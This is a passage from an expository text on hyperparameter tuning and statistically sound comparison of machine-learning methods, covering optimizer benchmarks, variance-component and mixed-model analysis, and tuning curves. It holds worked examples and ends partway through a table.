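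One study repeated a well-known comparison of three optimizers, searching over learning rates but leaving Adam's other settings at their defaults. Adam had the lowest accuracy, so a reader could reasonably conclude that adaptive optimizers are worse. The study then also tuned $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam's formula that most users never change, and all three optimizers performed about equally well.

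The formula explains why $\epsilon$ can matter so much. Adam updates a weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. If $\epsilon$ is far larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is almost constant and the update is roughly $(\eta/\epsilon)\,m$, which is SGD with momentum. In a later experiment, Cooper and colleagues settled on values of $\epsilon$ between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$, where Adam has almost stopped adapting. Their result is correct, but it partly reflects the fact that a large enough search space for Adam contains its competitor. Whether that still counts as Adam is a question about the target quantity, and no amount of data can answer it.

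Significance tests don't help here. The two experiments' confidence intervals supported opposite conclusions because each was calculated from the winners in its own search space. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistics is the wrong tool for this uncertainty because researchers don't draw their search spaces from a known probability distribution.

They turn to logic instead and imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose the search settings and the seeds, run searches for a total time $t$, and delete any results it dislikes. A procedure is safe if the demon cannot make the researcher believe a claim and also, with different choices, make the researcher believe its opposite. In symbols, where $B$ means "the researcher concludes" and $\Diamond_t$ means "the demon can bring about within time $t$", a safe procedure satisfies

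$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t Bp \wedge \Diamond_t B\neg p).$$

A researcher can always meet this condition by accepting a claim only if the results support it and the demon could not have produced results supporting the opposite. If this rule failed to meet the condition, the demon would have to be both able and unable to produce those opposite results. But the rule is hard to apply, because nobody can check everything the demon might do.

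Their practical version uses random search. The researcher runs $K\times R$ trials, divides them into $R$ groups of $K$, and draws a conclusion only if all the groups agree. To prove that this works, Cooper and colleagues limit the demon's choice of search distributions, so that no configuration is more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one as under another. The researcher is then safe if

$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

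The number of trials the honest researcher needs grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but it grows exponentially with $\gamma K$. Suppose trials are run in groups of 10 and the demon has time for 1,000 trials. If $\gamma=0.1$, so that the distributions differ by at most 11%, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If $\gamma=0.5$, the researcher needs 122 groups, or 1,220 trials, which is more than the demon has time for.

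The guarantee does not cover the Adam example, because one search fixed $\epsilon$ at its default and the other varied it, so the ratio between the two distributions has no upper limit. Cooper and colleagues dealt with this separately by shifting the range of $\epsilon$ until Adam's performance began to fall. Their advice to extend a range until results get worse is probably the most useful part of the defence for an ordinary experiment.

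They then ran 200 random trials for each optimizer and no longer required unanimity. They drew small samples from the stored results 10,000 times and recorded the majority verdict in each. In 78.8% of the samples, SGD did not outperform Adam. For SGD with momentum, the figure was 83.2%. A researcher who requires agreement in 75% of samples would accept both conclusions, but would accept neither if the threshold were 90%. The researcher has to choose the threshold by judgement and state it.

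### Weak baselines in language-model training

The same problem affects claims about how to train language models. AdamW, a variant of Adam, has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Many papers have proposed alternatives that supposedly reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) tested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW.

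Several papers proposing new optimizers used a baseline of AdamW with hyperparameters from the GPT-3 language model. Tuning only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A paper that compared its new optimizer with the untuned baseline could therefore have reported a twofold speedup without improving on tuned AdamW.

For models of up to about half a billion parameters, the researchers tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any improvement until no single change helped. This method could still miss a better combination of several changes, but they used it for every optimizer. With this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, for which the researchers extrapolated the hyperparameters from smaller models, the best alternatives were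 only about 1.1 times as fast.

The fall from 2 to 1.4 mostly reflects better tuning of the baseline. The further fall to 1.1 reflects model size and may not be permanent. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) modified Muon, one of the faster alternatives to AdamW, by keeping the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, the modified version was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon.

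Comparing optimizers with the same hyperparameters can be unfair. The best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends giving each optimizer a comparable tuning budget instead. It lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should cover, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

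Hyperparameter searches rarely include numerical precision, but precision alone can make one method appear better than another. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method called POET, whose published program stored the AdamW baseline in a 16-bit number format. In short runs, POET's loss was 0.031 nats (a unit of loss) lower than AdamW's. With 32-bit storage, the difference shrank to 0.009 nats, and in longer runs AdamW had the lower loss.

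Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues (2025), working at about the same time, ranked Muon above Mars. Wen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), while Wen's group used at least 400,000. The groups had different hardware, and each used batch sizes that suited it. Repeating runs with different seeds could not have revealed the effect of batch size to either group, because all of a group's runs would have used similar batches.

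The ranking of optimizers can also depend on when they are measured. The loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Muon was the best optimizer when models trained on relatively little data for their size, but two other optimizers overtook it at eight times the usual amount of data.

### Does tuning matter less in larger models?

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found evidence that larger language models are easier to tune, which would help because nobody can afford hundreds of trials with a very large model. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly drawn configurations, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and several other settings. They measured loss in bits per character, where lower is better. The share of configurations that came within 0.1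 bits of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

These shares determine how many trials a random search needs. If a fraction $p$ of the space is good enough, the chance that at least one of $n$ trials lands there is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Parameters | Share within 0.1 bits | Chance of success with 4 trials | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 7.9% | 28% | 37 |
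| 134 million | 28.1% | 73% | 10 |

Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change near the best configuration noticeably affects the loss. This number fell towards one as the models grew.

Difficulty tuning small models misled earlier research on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Many researchers had concluded that these laws break down below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger ones. With 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they could see no law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. By comparison, switching among six ways of counting parameters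 made little difference. When researchers try only a few configurations, each small model misses its best loss by a different random amount, which hides the trend.

This supports searching thoroughly at small sizes, where searching takes less compute. It gives weaker support for worrying less about tuning in large models, because the largest model tested had 268 million parameters, far fewer than a modern commercial model. The shares also depend on the search space. Learning rates ranged over four powers of ten, and adding a fifth that contained no good values would cut the 28.1% to 22.5%. Every run used the same fixed seeds, so the experiment provides little information about training noise.

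The margin of 0.1 bits per character is also wide compared with the differences researchers argue about. At four to five characters per token, it is about 0.3 nats per token, ten times POET's original lead over AdamW. Two configurations could both count as near-optimal by this standard and still differ by far more than POET and AdamW did.

A search with fewer trials can still take more computation. Training one model with 134 million parameters takes as much computation as training 1,024 models with 4 million each, because larger models also train on more data. Ten trials at the larger size therefore take about 277 times as much computation as 37 at the smaller size. Researchers run very few trials with their largest models, and the spread among winners is greatest when searches are short.

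Some designs stay hard to tune even as they grow. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. As the models grew, good configurations became much more common when normalization came before each main block of computation, but only slightly more common when it came after, and many of those configurations remained stuck at a poor loss. A new architecture might behave like either one, and a researcher cannot know which without trying several sizes.

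Instead of searching at full size, researchers usually tune a small model and carry its hyperparameters over. This works only if the best values don't change much with model size. Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the best learning rate for AdamW and ordinary Muon shifted by a factor of two to four as models got wider or deeper. With their modified optimizers, it shifted by a factor of about 1.4, one step on the grid of learning rates they tried. A large model may tolerate a small shift, but a fourfold one is risky in a close comparison. Transferred values may also have affected the disagreement over Muon. In its larger experiments, Semenov's group carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models and did not retune them for some optimizers. The other group searched more widely on models of roughly similar size and generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best.

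## Splitting the variance into components

Scoring every model trained in a hyperparameter search on every test item gives a table with a row for each item and a column for each configuration. Most papers publish only the average of the best column. Variance-component analysis uses the whole table to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the items, how much from each hyperparameter and how much from neither. A researcher can then replace the invented variances in the earlier examples with measured ones.

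The statistician Ronald Fisher laid the foundations for splitting variance into components in a 1925 textbook. In 1963, Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser extended the idea into generalizability theory, a framework for assessments in which a person's mark depends partly on the marker and the questions. Each such condition of measurement is called a facet. In *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, Riezler and Hagmann (2021) apply the theory to machine learning, with test sentences in place of people and hyperparameters as the facets.

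### A table worked by hand

Suppose a researcher trains two models with different settings of one hyperparameter and scores each out of 10 on three test items.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Item 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Item 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Setting average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Each score is the overall average plus an item effect, a setting effect and a remainder. Item 3 is 2.5 points below average and setting B is 1 point below, which predicts a score of 1.5. The actual score is 1, so the remainder is −0.5.

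Squaring each kind of effect and adding over all six scores gives 2 × (2² + 0.5² + 2.5²) = 21 for items, 3 × (1² + 1²) = 6 for settings and 1 for the remainders. These add up to 28, the sum of the squared distances of the six scores from 5. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (2 for items, 1 for settings and 2 for remainders) gives mean squares of 10.5, 6 and 0.5.

The mean squares still mix the sources, because noise alone would make the item averages differ even if all the items were equally hard. Hagmann (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning Experiments*, derives what each mean square equals on average with $n$ items and $m$ settings:

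$$E[MS_{\text{items}}]=m\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2,\qquad E[MS_{\text{settings}}]=n\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2,\qquad E[MS_{\text{remainder}}]=\sigma_e^2.$$

Solving these with the observed values gives the variance components:

- items: $\sigma_s^2=(10.5-0.5)/2=5$
- settings: $\sigma_h^2=(6-0.5)/3=1.83$
- residual: $\sigma_e^2=0.5$

The residual includes both random noise and interactions, such as setting B being unusually bad for item 3. With only one score in each cell of the table, nobody can separate the two.

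The reliability coefficient is the share of the total variance that comes from the items:

$$\varphi=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_h^2+\sigma_e^2}=\frac{5}{7.33}=0.68.$$

$\varphi$ is also the correlation between two scores for the same item under two randomly chosen settings. If $\varphi$ is close to 1, an item's score hardly depends on the setting. Riezler and Hagmann use thresholds from a guideline in a journal of chiropractic medicine: values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent.

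A simpler calculation with no setting effect gives approximately the same coefficient, although Hagmann argues that the two are the same. In the hand-worked table, the simpler calculation moves the setting effect's variance into the residual, which lowers the item component from 5 to 4.08 and the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.64. The difference disappears as the number of settings grows, and there is almost none in Hagmann's own tables, which have between 27 and 1,536 models.

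### More items or more settings

The components can also predict how precise an average would be in a study of a different size. If the researcher draws new items and new settings each time, the average over $n$ items and $m$ settings has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_h^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}.$$

The middle term does not contain $n$, so adding items never shrinks it.

| Items | Settings | Variance of the average | Standard error |
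|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

This is the same limit that Bouthillier and colleagues found for repeated seeds after a single search.

Researchers in generalizability theory developed this kind of calculation to plan studies. They estimate the components from a small pilot study, then work out how many raters or questions the real study needs. In Hagmann's example, ten people each judged five machine translations three times, either by marking the wrong words or by correcting the text. The reliability coefficient for a single judgement was 12% for marking and 60% for correcting. Based on the published components, averaging over three raters would raise the coefficient for correcting to about 82%, while averaging over twelve would raise the coefficient for marking to only about 62%.

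### Fixed effects, random effects and nested models

The hand calculation needs a complete table. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses linear mixed-effects models, which also work when some combinations are missing and can compare two systems at the same time.

The word "mixed" refers to two kinds of effect. A fixed effect describes levels that the researcher has observed in full and wants to know about individually, such as the baseline and the new system. A random effect describes levels that stand for a larger population, such as test sentences. The model assumes that random effects follow a normal distribution, and its main output for them is the variance of that distribution. In matrix form,

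$$Y=X\beta+Zb+\varepsilon,\qquad b\sim N(0,\Psi),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\Lambda).$$

Here $Y$ lists the scores, $\beta$ the fixed effects, $b$ the random effects and $\varepsilon$ the residuals. In models like those in this section, $X$ and $Z$ are tables of zeros and ones that record which effects apply to which score. The covariance matrix of the scores is $Z\Psi Z^\top+\Lambda$. With the components from the hand-worked table, the covariance between two scores is 5 if they share an item, 1.83 if they share a setting, and zero if they share neither. An ordinary regression would treat all six scores as independent.

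To test whether two systems differ, Hagmann and colleagues fit two models to the sentence-level scores:

$$m_0:\;Y=\beta+b_s+\varepsilon,\qquad m_1:\;Y=\beta+\beta_c I_c+b_s+\varepsilon.$$

The indicator $I_c$ is 1 for scores from the new system and 0 for scores from the baseline, $\beta_c$ is the difference between their averages, and $b_s$ is the effect of sentence $s$. The models are nested, because setting $\beta_c$ to zero turns $m_1$ into $m_0$. The likelihood of a model measures how probable it makes the observed scores when its parameters take their best-fitting values. If the likelihoods are $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, the test statistic is

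$$W=2(\log \ell_1-\log \ell_0).$$

When the systems are equally good and there is plenty of data, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The "plenty of data" condition matters. If settings A and B in the hand-worked table are the two systems, the differences between them are 2, 1 and 3 points, so $W = 3\log 7 = 5.84$ and the p-value is 0.016. An exact paired t-test on the same differences gives a p-value of 0.074. With thousands of sentences, the approximation is very good for a model that has only a sentence effect, but it becomes doubtful again if the result depends on a random effect with only three levels.

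The sentence effect can make the test much more sensitive. Hagmann reanalysed an experiment that used two kinds of human feedback to improve a translation system, with three seeds for each kind and 1,041 test sentences. An analysis that averaged over seeds and ignored which scores came from the same sentence showed no significant difference between the systems (p = 0.517). Keeping all the scores and adding a sentence effect cut the residual variance from 0.258 to 0.059 and brought the p-value below 0.0001. Most of the gain probably came from pairing the scores by sentence, which a paired test on the averages would also have done, although Hagmann presents the result as a case against averaging over seeds.

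A mixed model can also show on which kinds of input one system is better. Hagmann and colleagues add a property of the input to the model, such as how easy a text is to read, along with its interaction with the system. They then test whether the difference between the systems changes with that property.

### A summarization record

The main example in Hagmann and colleagues' paper is BART+R3F, a way of fine-tuning the language model BART that Aghajanyan and colleagues published in 2021. At the time, it had the best score on Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results, for summarizing news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. During training, R3F adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the input and penalizes the model if its output changes. This is meant to stop fine-tuning from destroying what the model learned in pretraining. A regularization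 hyperparameter, $\lambda$, controls the strength of the penalty.

The scores are Rouge measures, which compare a generated summary with a human one. Rouge-1 counts shared words, Rouge-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and Rouge-L uses the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order. The original paper reported a Rouge-1 of 44.38 for the new method and 44.16 for plain BART. Its results were the best of ten runs with unknown seeds, and it listed options for the hyperparameters: 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 for $\lambda$, and either a normal or a uniform distribution for the noise.

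Hagmann and colleagues trained 30 models of the new method, using every combination of these options and five new seeds. They trained the baseline with 18 seeds. The best model of the new method did better than the best baseline model on all three measures, with a Rouge-1 of 44.72 against 44.15. The differences were significant but small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

They then compared all 30 models with all 18. The baseline now won clearly:

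| Measure | Baseline, 18 runs | BART+R3F, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-1 | 44.15 | 41.06 |
| Rouge-2 | 21.30 | 19.00 |
| Rouge-L | 40.84 | 36.40 |

The baseline's scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points across seeds, so Hagmann and colleagues looked for the cause in the new method. They fitted a model with random effects for the article, $\lambda$, the seed and the noise distribution, and found these shares of the variance:

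| Component | Rouge-1 | Rouge-2 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 55.8% | 62.7% | 47.9% |
| Regularization ($\lambda$) | 15.0% | 8.3% | 28.4% |
| Seed | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Noise distribution | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Residual | 27.1% | 28.3% | 23.4% |

The first row is the reliability coefficient, which is moderate for Rouge-1 and Rouge-2 and poor for Rouge-L. Among the hyperparameters, $\lambda$ contributes the most variance on every measure, and scores were lower at its largest value, 0.1. If the other two values did about as well as the baseline, the models with $\lambda=0.1$ must have averaged about 35 on Rouge-1 to bring the overall average down to 41.06.

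The scores differ between the published versions of the study. The conference version of *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* gives 44.41 against 44.09 for the best models and 42.21 against 44.15 for the full comparison. The winners are the same in both versions, but the reversal is smaller in the conference version. The variance components are also the same, and they fit the later averages better. Scores of 44.15 for two values of $\lambda$ and 35 for one have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points, close to the 5.0 implied by the Rouge-1 component. The conference averages imply about 3.4.

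On Rouge-2, the best new model's advantage was larger for articles that were easy to read or used common words. Hagmann and colleagues say such articles make up less than a quarter of the data.

The original paper reported a much larger gain, from 24.19 to 30.31 on Rouge-1, for a second dataset of informal Reddit posts. It did not specify the data split, so Hagmann and colleagues used another group's. On that split, the best new model was significantly better only on Rouge-2, by a small margin, and the hyperparameters contributed almost no variance. In slides on the study, Riezler and Hagmann give reliability coefficients of around 80% for this dataset. A method can thus depend heavily on a hyperparameter for one dataset and hardly at all for another.

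Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the record depended on finding the right value of a single hyperparameter, even though R3F was meant to make fine-tuning less sensitive to such choices. This is a fair criticism of the method's stability. But comparing averages puts R3F at a disadvantage, because the baseline has no $\lambda$ to set badly. Anyone tuning R3F would notice the nine-point drop on the development set and discard $\lambda = 0.1$.

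### From one summary to the average score

The percentages in the table describe the variance of the score for a single summary. A benchmark score is an average over the whole test set, and the picture changes completely. The usual CNN/DailyMail test set has about 11,500 articles, so the contribution of the articles shrinks by that factor, while every article shares the same $\lambda$, seed and noise distribution. For the average Rouge-1 score of one randomly chosen model from the grid, the components give:

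| Component | Variance in one summary's score (squared points) | Variance in the average score (squared points) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article and residual | 138.7 | 0.012 | 0.04% |
| Regularization ($\lambda$) | 25.4 | 25.4 | 94% |
| Seed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Noise distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% |

The seed component makes up less than 1% of the variance, and Hagmann and colleagues call it negligible. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1 points, nearly twice the best new model's 0.57-point lead over the best baseline, so it can be large enough to decide which system wins.

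Using only the article component, the standard error from the choice of test articles is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.00923}{11{,}500}}\approx 0.09 \text{ Rouge points}.$$

If the three values of $\lambda$ were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of the average over them would be

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.00254}{3}}\approx 2.9 \text{ Rouge points}.$$

The second figure is more than 30 times the first. The 2.9 is the uncertainty in the average performance of R3F when somebody picks $\lambda$ without looking at any results. It does not imply that the published score of 44.38 is uncertain by several points, because the winners of repeated searches can vary far less, as in the earlier example. Here, repeated searches over the same three values would almost always reject 0.1. They might alternate between 0.001 and 0.01, but this would hardly change the score if those two perform about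 equally well.

A researcher who had kept the development scores could use the table of 30 models to roughly simulate repeated searches, resampling the development articles and seeds and selecting a winner each time. The variance components alone are not enough for this, because they don't show which values of $\lambda$ are good.

### Three hand-picked values

A random effect assumes that its levels are a random sample from a population. Aghajanyan and colleagues chose 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, presumably because they are round numbers that cover a plausible range. It isn't clear what population these values would represent. If the researcher cares only about these three values, $\lambda$ should be a fixed effect. In that case, the study has observed every level, so $\lambda$ adds no sampling error to the average over the grid.

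Even if the values were a random sample, three would be too few to estimate a variance well, just as three seeds were in the Greek study. For $\lambda$, the estimated standard deviation is 5.0 Rouge-1 points, but the true value could be anywhere from 2.6 to 32. The noise distribution has only two levels, so the estimate of its variance is even less certain.

Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, came closer to meeting the assumption by drawing configurations at random. They studied three image classifiers designed to learn a new category from a few examples, each with two optimizers. For each pair of classifier and optimizer, they used ten seeds, drew 15 random configurations per seed, and trained each configuration ten times with the same seed, for a total of 9,000 runs. In their mixed model, the variance was 0.00179 for configurations, 0.00003 for seeds and 0.00043 for the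 residual, equivalent to standard deviations in accuracy of 4.2, 0.6 and 2.1 percentage points.

Random sampling makes the configuration component easier to interpret, but here the component combines very different search spaces. One classifier's learning rate could vary by a factor of a thousand, while another's came from a narrow normal distribution around 0.005. The 4.2-point figure combines all three classifiers and may not be right for any of them.

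The bounds of a grid affect the result as much as the number of values does. If the R3F grid had stopped at 0.01, most of the $\lambda$ component would probably have disappeared, and the baseline might not have won. Adding a value of 1 could have made R3F look even worse. Hagmann tested the effect of the bounds on the translation system by training 324 models on the original grid and 1,536 on a wider one, which included a large learning rate and no dropout. The reliability coefficient fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. In their tutorial, Riezler and Hagmann add that the wider grid removed the significant difference between the new system and the baseline. Hagmann recommends that researchers either include extreme values in the grid or explicitly exclude them when they define the method. Excluding them explicitly at least lets readers see which choice produced the result.

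Seeds need different treatment from other hyperparameters. Riezler and Hagmann trained 12,150 small networks to predict a score for organ failure in intensive-care patients, using every combination of six hyperparameters and three seeds. The number of hidden layers accounted for 31.0% of the variance, the learning rate for 6.2% and the seed for 0.008%. The seed component understates training noise because it only measures whether a particular seed, such as 6483, is lucky for every configuration, which there is no reason to expect. Most of the luck in a single training run goes into the residual (61.2%), which also includes all the interactions between hyperparameters. The R3F analysis has the same limitation. Giving each training run its own random effect, within its configuration, would measure training noise more directly.

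### The missing configuration effect

The two statistical models in Hagmann and colleagues' significance test have a random effect for sentences but none for configurations. Hagmann argues that the sentence effect makes the remaining errors independent, as long as the researcher chooses the configurations in advance or draws them independently. This argument works for scores from different configurations on the same sentence, but not for scores from the same trained model on different sentences, because a model trained with a bad value of $\lambda$ will do badly on nearly all sentences.

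Adding a configuration effect $b_k$ would give

$$Y=\beta+\beta_c I_c+b_s+b_k+\varepsilon.$$

The effect on the R3F comparison would be enormous. Without $b_k$, the model treats the 30 new models and 18 baselines as providing more than half a million scores whose errors are independent. The standard error of the difference between the systems is then about 0.02 Rouge-1 points, and the observed difference of 3.1 points is more than 100 standard errors from zero. A model with random effects for $\lambda$, the seed and the noise distribution would give a standard error of about

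$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.00254}{3}+\frac{0.00012}{5}+\frac{0.00005}{2}}\approx 3.0 \text{ points},$$

so the same difference would be about one standard error. It would be nowhere near significant, especially since the uncertainty now depends mainly on three values of $\lambda$. Giving each of the 30 configurations an independent effect would not be enough either, because the ten models with the same $\lambda$ succeed or fail together. The baseline would also need a smaller variance of its own, because its runs barely differed.

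Both calculations can be correct, but they estimate different quantities. The published test shows that these 30 models are worse on average than these 18 on articles of this kind. The version with hyperparameter effects tests whether R3F would be worse on average over new values of $\lambda$ from the same imagined population, and three values are too few to determine this. Neither test compares the methods after tuning.

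The claim that a mixed model can include "arbitrary" sources of noise in a significance test holds only if the researcher gives each source its own term. Adding scores from more configurations without such a term makes the p-value smaller but doesn't account for the variation between configurations.

### Reliable for sentences or for systems

In generalizability theory, the researcher must choose which objects to measure. A school exam measures pupils, so differences between pupils are the signal and differences between examiners are noise. Hagmann and colleagues measure test sentences, so their coefficient is high when some sentences are consistently harder than others, whatever the hyperparameters. This helps identify which inputs a method handles well, but a benchmark is usually meant to compare systems.

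The hand-worked table shows how much this choice matters. With items as the objects, the coefficient is 0.68. Now suppose that the two columns are two finished systems, and that the researcher wants to know how reliably the three items rank them. The differences between systems, with a variance of 1.83, become the signal. Both systems answer the same items, so the difficulty of an item cancels, and only the residual counts as noise:

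$$\frac{1.83}{1.83+0.5/3}=0.92.$$

The coefficient for sentences can also rise for reasons unrelated to the method. If the researcher replaced the three items with a more varied set that raised the item variance from 5 to 20, $\varphi$ would increase from 0.68 to 0.90, even though the scores depended on the setting as much as before. Coefficients from two datasets are therefore hard to compare, and part of the gap between 56% on the news articles and about 80% on the Reddit posts may come from the texts themselves.

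A study comparing several methods would need a sample of configurations for each. The variance between methods would be the signal, and the variance between configurations of the same method would be part of the noise. To measure performance after tuning, the study would instead need several complete hyperparameter searches per method, and would analyze only the best configuration from each search.

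Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no standard definition of a hyperparameter search, no clear line between hyperparameters and fixed design choices, and no formal criteria for choosing comparable ranges for different families of models. They therefore present their method as a way to understand an experiment, not as a decisive criterion for ranking models. Its main practical advantage is that it can reuse scores from a completed search. However, an adaptive search tries more configurations in regions that look promising, so the variance components will describe those regions more than the whole search space.

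## Reporting performance as a function of tuning effort

If the researcher in the review study kept the development scores of all 20 random search trials, those scores are enough to estimate how well a search with 5 or 10 trials would have done and how much its result would have varied. A tuning curve plots the estimated expected or median best score for each number of trials, and drawing one from saved scores takes no extra training.

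### The best of k trials

In random search, every trial draws its configuration and seed independently from the same distributions. With fixed training and development sets, the development scores are therefore independent draws from a single distribution. Write $F(y)$ for the probability that one trial scores $y$ or less. The best of $k$ trials scores $y$ or less only if all $k$ of them do, and because the trials are independent, their probabilities multiply:

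$$P(\text{best of } k\le y)=F(y)^k.$$

The 36% chance, calculated earlier, that 20 trials all miss the best 5% of a search space is the special case with $F(y)=0.95$ and $k=20$. For a loss, where lower is better, the probability that all $k$ trials are worse than $y$ is $(1-F(y))^k$, by the same argument.

The rule is standard in statistics. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, used it to make published results comparable. They pointed out that the score of a "best single model" depends on how many models the researchers trained, which papers usually didn't report.

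### A worked example

Suppose a search of five trials produced development scores of 70, 72, 75, 80 and 81. Nobody knows the true $F$, so Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replace it with the share of observed scores at or below $y$. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Four of the five scores are 80 or less, so the best of two trials is 80 or less with probability $(4/5)^2=0.64$. It is 75 or less with probability $(3/5)^2=0.36$. The probability that it is exactly 80 is the difference, 0.28. Repeating this for each score gives the expected best of two:

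$$0.04\times70+0.12\times72+0.20\times75+0.28\times80+0.36\times81=78.0.$$

The same five probabilities give a standard deviation of 3.6 points, which estimates how much the best development score would vary across two-trial searches on the same data.

With $B$ observed scores sorted from lowest to highest, $y_{(1)},\dots,y_{(B)}$, the general formula is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^k-\left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^k\right]y_{(j)}.$$

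A researcher could get nearly the same number by repeatedly drawing sets of $k$ scores from the log with replacement and averaging the highest score from each set. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) shows that this average converges to the formula's value as the number of sets grows, so resampling is unnecessary. The formula requires the score of every trial, not just the best score so far.

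### When the winner depends on the budget

Dodge and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. One was logistic regression, a simple method that weights the words in a sentence, and the other was a convolutional neural network. The researchers ran 50 random trials of each. The network's best accuracy on the development set was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression, so the network would have won the usual comparison. According to the tuning curves, logistic regression has the higher expected accuracy for searches of fewer than about 10 trials, and the network does better in longer ones.

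Comparing the models by number of trials favors the network. One training run took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a researcher could fit about 25 logistic regressions in the time it takes to train one network. If performance were plotted against time instead, the crossing point would come later.

In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues used time as the budget. They compared three ways of representing words in a classifier: fixed word vectors, the pretrained language model ELMo kept frozen, and ELMo trained further on the task. The fixed vectors were best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for budgets between about six hours and a day, and further-trained ELMo for longer budgets, such as ten days. An earlier paper had recommended frozen ELMo, which was best for only part of this range.

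A tuning curve can also show roughly how much tuning went into an old result. A 2018 paper introduced a model called DGEM and reported that it beat three others at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Dodge and colleagues tuned all four, a simple word-overlap baseline needed about 2 trials to match its published accuracy in expectation, while DGEM needed about 20. All four improved substantially with more trials, and which one did best depended on the number of trials. This suggests that the baselines had received too little tuning. The evidence is indirect, because the 2018 paper did not describe its search and Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search spaces themselves.

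### The dispute over bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the plug-in formula's estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless all scores are the same. This happens because the formula treats scores as drawn with replacement. Two draws from the five scores pick the same score twice in one case out of five, and the repeat gives the search no second chance to do better, whereas a real second trial would draw a new configuration.

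The remedy is to average the higher score in each of the ten pairs of different scores. The higher score is 81 in four pairs, 80 in three, 75 in two and 72 in one, so the average is 78.6. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many searches.

| Trials | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
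| 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 |

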